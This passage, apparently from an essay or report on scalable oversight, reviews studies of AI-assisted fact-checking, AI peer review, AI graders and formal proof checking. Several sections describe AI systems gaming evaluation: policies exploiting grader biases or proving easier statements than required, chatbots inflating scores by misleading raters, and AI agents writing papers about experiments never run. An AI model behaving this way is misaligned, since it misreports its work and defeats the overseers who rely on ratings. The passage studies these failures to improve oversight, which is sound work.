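Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) add in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with one such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

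Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking. Raters judged whether single sentences from AI answers were accurate, and an AI assistant searched the web for them. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, raters were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% of the time with search results and quoted evidence. Adding the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any version, and neither did showing two opposing cases.

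When raters saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were 86% accurate on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% unaided. On sentences it had misjudged, its conclusions misled them, and they did worse than with no help. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences it had judged correctly and did not lower accuracy on the others.

Hurried raters have more reason to follow an AI's verdict because doing so saves effort. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first.

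In a later wave of the experiment, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped, and showing verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, but time may also have contributed. Raters spent an average of 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first wave and 4.6 in the later one. Part of that increase may be time spent reading the assistant's output, because the later figure includes raters who had help.

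Pointing evaluators to the evidence can save time and reduce errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant for courts that rule on lawsuits the defendant hasn't answered. The assistant cites the documents in the case file that bear on each legal requirement. It reduced 66 law students' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on the requirements that take the most searching.

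*ExCritique* (2026) describes a tool that helps people find patterns of error across many AI-written explanations. In a small test with a ten-minute limit, participants identified an average of 2.44 potential issues with the tool and 1.69 without it. This is a count of suspicions, so it doesn't show whether people judged the explanations more accurately.

### Marked passages

Raters can also give more information in nearly the same time. When raters in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, the time per pair of answers rose only from 419 to 455 seconds. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and training treated each new version as better than the one before it. Raters disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so each pair of answers yielded about ten training comparisons instead of one.

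People preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to a 73% win rate. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. Most of the gain remained when training used only the original answer and the final rewrite.

The method should weaken the reward for polish, because two versions that differ in one passage have nearly the same length, layout and tone. In an ordinary comparison, a polished answer can win despite an error the rater missed, and training then favours both the polish and the error. With this method, an error the rater doesn't mark usually stays in both versions, so training neither rewards nor penalises it. But raters can mark a passage because they dislike its style. The effect on correctness is also unknown, because CH-Wang and colleagues measured only which answers people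 and an AI judge preferred.

### Simulated consequences

Raters who know how things turned out need less time to judge whether advice was good. Liang and colleagues found that a shopping chatbot became more honest when the judge learned whether the purchase was suitable before rating the chatbot's answer. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes unethical, so the researchers propose simulating them. A model predicts what the user will do and what will follow, and the evaluator reads the prediction before rating the answer.

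An ordinary rater has to predict the consequences herself, and the answer she is rating can influence her prediction, so a chatbot can raise its score by making her too optimistic. If the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine the outcome, the chatbot can't improve that outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulating model is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

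Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. Models trained on simulated outcomes from only the shopping task also did better on general tests of truthfulness and invented facts.

The simulation still needs reliable information. In the shopping task, a table listed every product's features, so it was easy to determine whether a television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for someone deciding whether to leave her job, so a simulated outcome would be an AI model's prediction, and the rater would have little chance of checking it in three minutes.

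### AI help for peer reviewers

Conferences have tested AI assistance on a much larger scale than AI developers have reported for raters. At ICLR 2025, an AI system read submitted reviews and suggested how to make vague or unprofessional comments more useful. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the randomised trial, which covered more than 20,000 reviews. The system sent suggestions on 43% of them. Reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews, which became clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers discussed the papers more.

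This is good evidence that a short prompt can improve how reviewers explain themselves. It is weaker evidence about their judgement of the papers, because the system commented on the review and didn't look for errors the reviewer had missed. In surveys and interviews by Chen and colleagues, reviewers welcomed help with clarity but doubted that the suggestions had much substance. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT made it easier for reviewers to express their judgements but saved them no time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

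The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced the AI reviews in under a day for less than $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised its own draft. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers.

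Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses and rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews as more prone to overemphasising minor issues, containing technical errors and making unhelpful suggestions. Of the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

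These ratings are the respondents' opinions of the reviews, and respondents knew which ones came from an AI. They also called the AI reviews too long. The experiment with padded reviews showed that length can raise a review's ratings for thoroughness and understanding even when the extra text adds nothing. Long reviews also take up the time of the committee members they are meant to help.

Biswas and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 783 papers with planted errors. It reported 64% of the errors, while the same AI model with a single instruction reported 43%. The system reported 76% of errors of correctness but 45% of errors about a paper's significance. One AI model wrote the errors and another decided whether the reviews caught them, which may have favoured the system. These results can't be compared with those of the *BMJ* reviewers described earlier, who found about a third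 of the major errors in their papers, because the papers and the errors were so different.

### AI graders in place of people

AI graders don't run short of time the way people do. A developer who wants more careful grading can pay for more computing, and the grader checks the last item of the day as carefully as the first. Replacing hurried raters with AI graders would therefore remove one cause of shallow checking.

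But AI graders can still reward appearances. Liu and colleagues' paper on the game between authors and reviewers describes a study in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. In another study, rewording a paper without changing its content changed its AI review scores.

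An AI grader can gain more from access to the underlying work than from rereading the manuscript, because rereading can't reveal a fault that shows only in the code or other records. Liu and colleagues also cite an audit of automated research in which detection of hidden faults was 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with the code and other records.

AI graders also have biases. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured long answers and their own output, and were influenced by the order of the answers. If an AI grader supplies the reward, the policy can earn more of it by imitating the grader's habits. The errors of human raters with different tastes might partly cancel out, but copies of one AI grader share the same biases.

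An AI can grade the items it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by having their model judge each sentence 50 times and counting how often it reached the same verdict. The model alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the 280 least certain sentences (15%) were instead decided by a majority vote of raters with access to the evidence.

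This division of labour misses errors that the AI makes with confidence. By these figures, the model misjudged about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those never reached a person because they were above the confidence threshold. Training could make the problem worse, because rewards from the AI grader encourage a policy to produce output that the grader confidently misjudges. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that tests of AI reviewers on a fixed set of papers can overestimate reliability once authors can adapt to the reviewer. Developers would need people to audit some of the confident judgements as well.

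### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof checkers accept or reject a proof regardless of how persuasive the writing is. In a language such as Lean, the author writes each step of a proof in code, and a small program checks that it follows from the axioms and earlier results. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as the rejection of every wrong solution, however it is written. Their trained verifiers came close to this against the attacks they tried, but a proof checker is built to guarantee it, apart from bugs in the checker.

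A proof of correctness also covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a program that passes two easy tests, like those Wen and colleagues used as a reward, may fail on other inputs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement can look right and mean something else. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. A policy that writes both the statement and the proof could earn its reward by proving something easier than the task required. Developers can prevent this by settling the statement before training. The evaluator then spends her limited time checking a few lines of definitions, and the computer checks the proof, however long it is.

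Mathematics allows this, and so does software whose purpose can be specified exactly, but few other tasks do. A sorting program, for example, must output the same items it was given, in order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a good story, a kind reply or sound career advice. Elasky and colleagues note that training for tasks such as creative writing and experiment design still relies heavily on expert labels or AI ratings.

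A program can check parts of some answers even when the whole answer has no formal proof. In the opening case, a program could check in a fraction of a second whether every quotation appears in the 4,000-word document. That would expose invented quotations and leave the rater her three minutes for the rest. The program would not catch the quotation that means the opposite in context, but it could show her the paragraph it came from.
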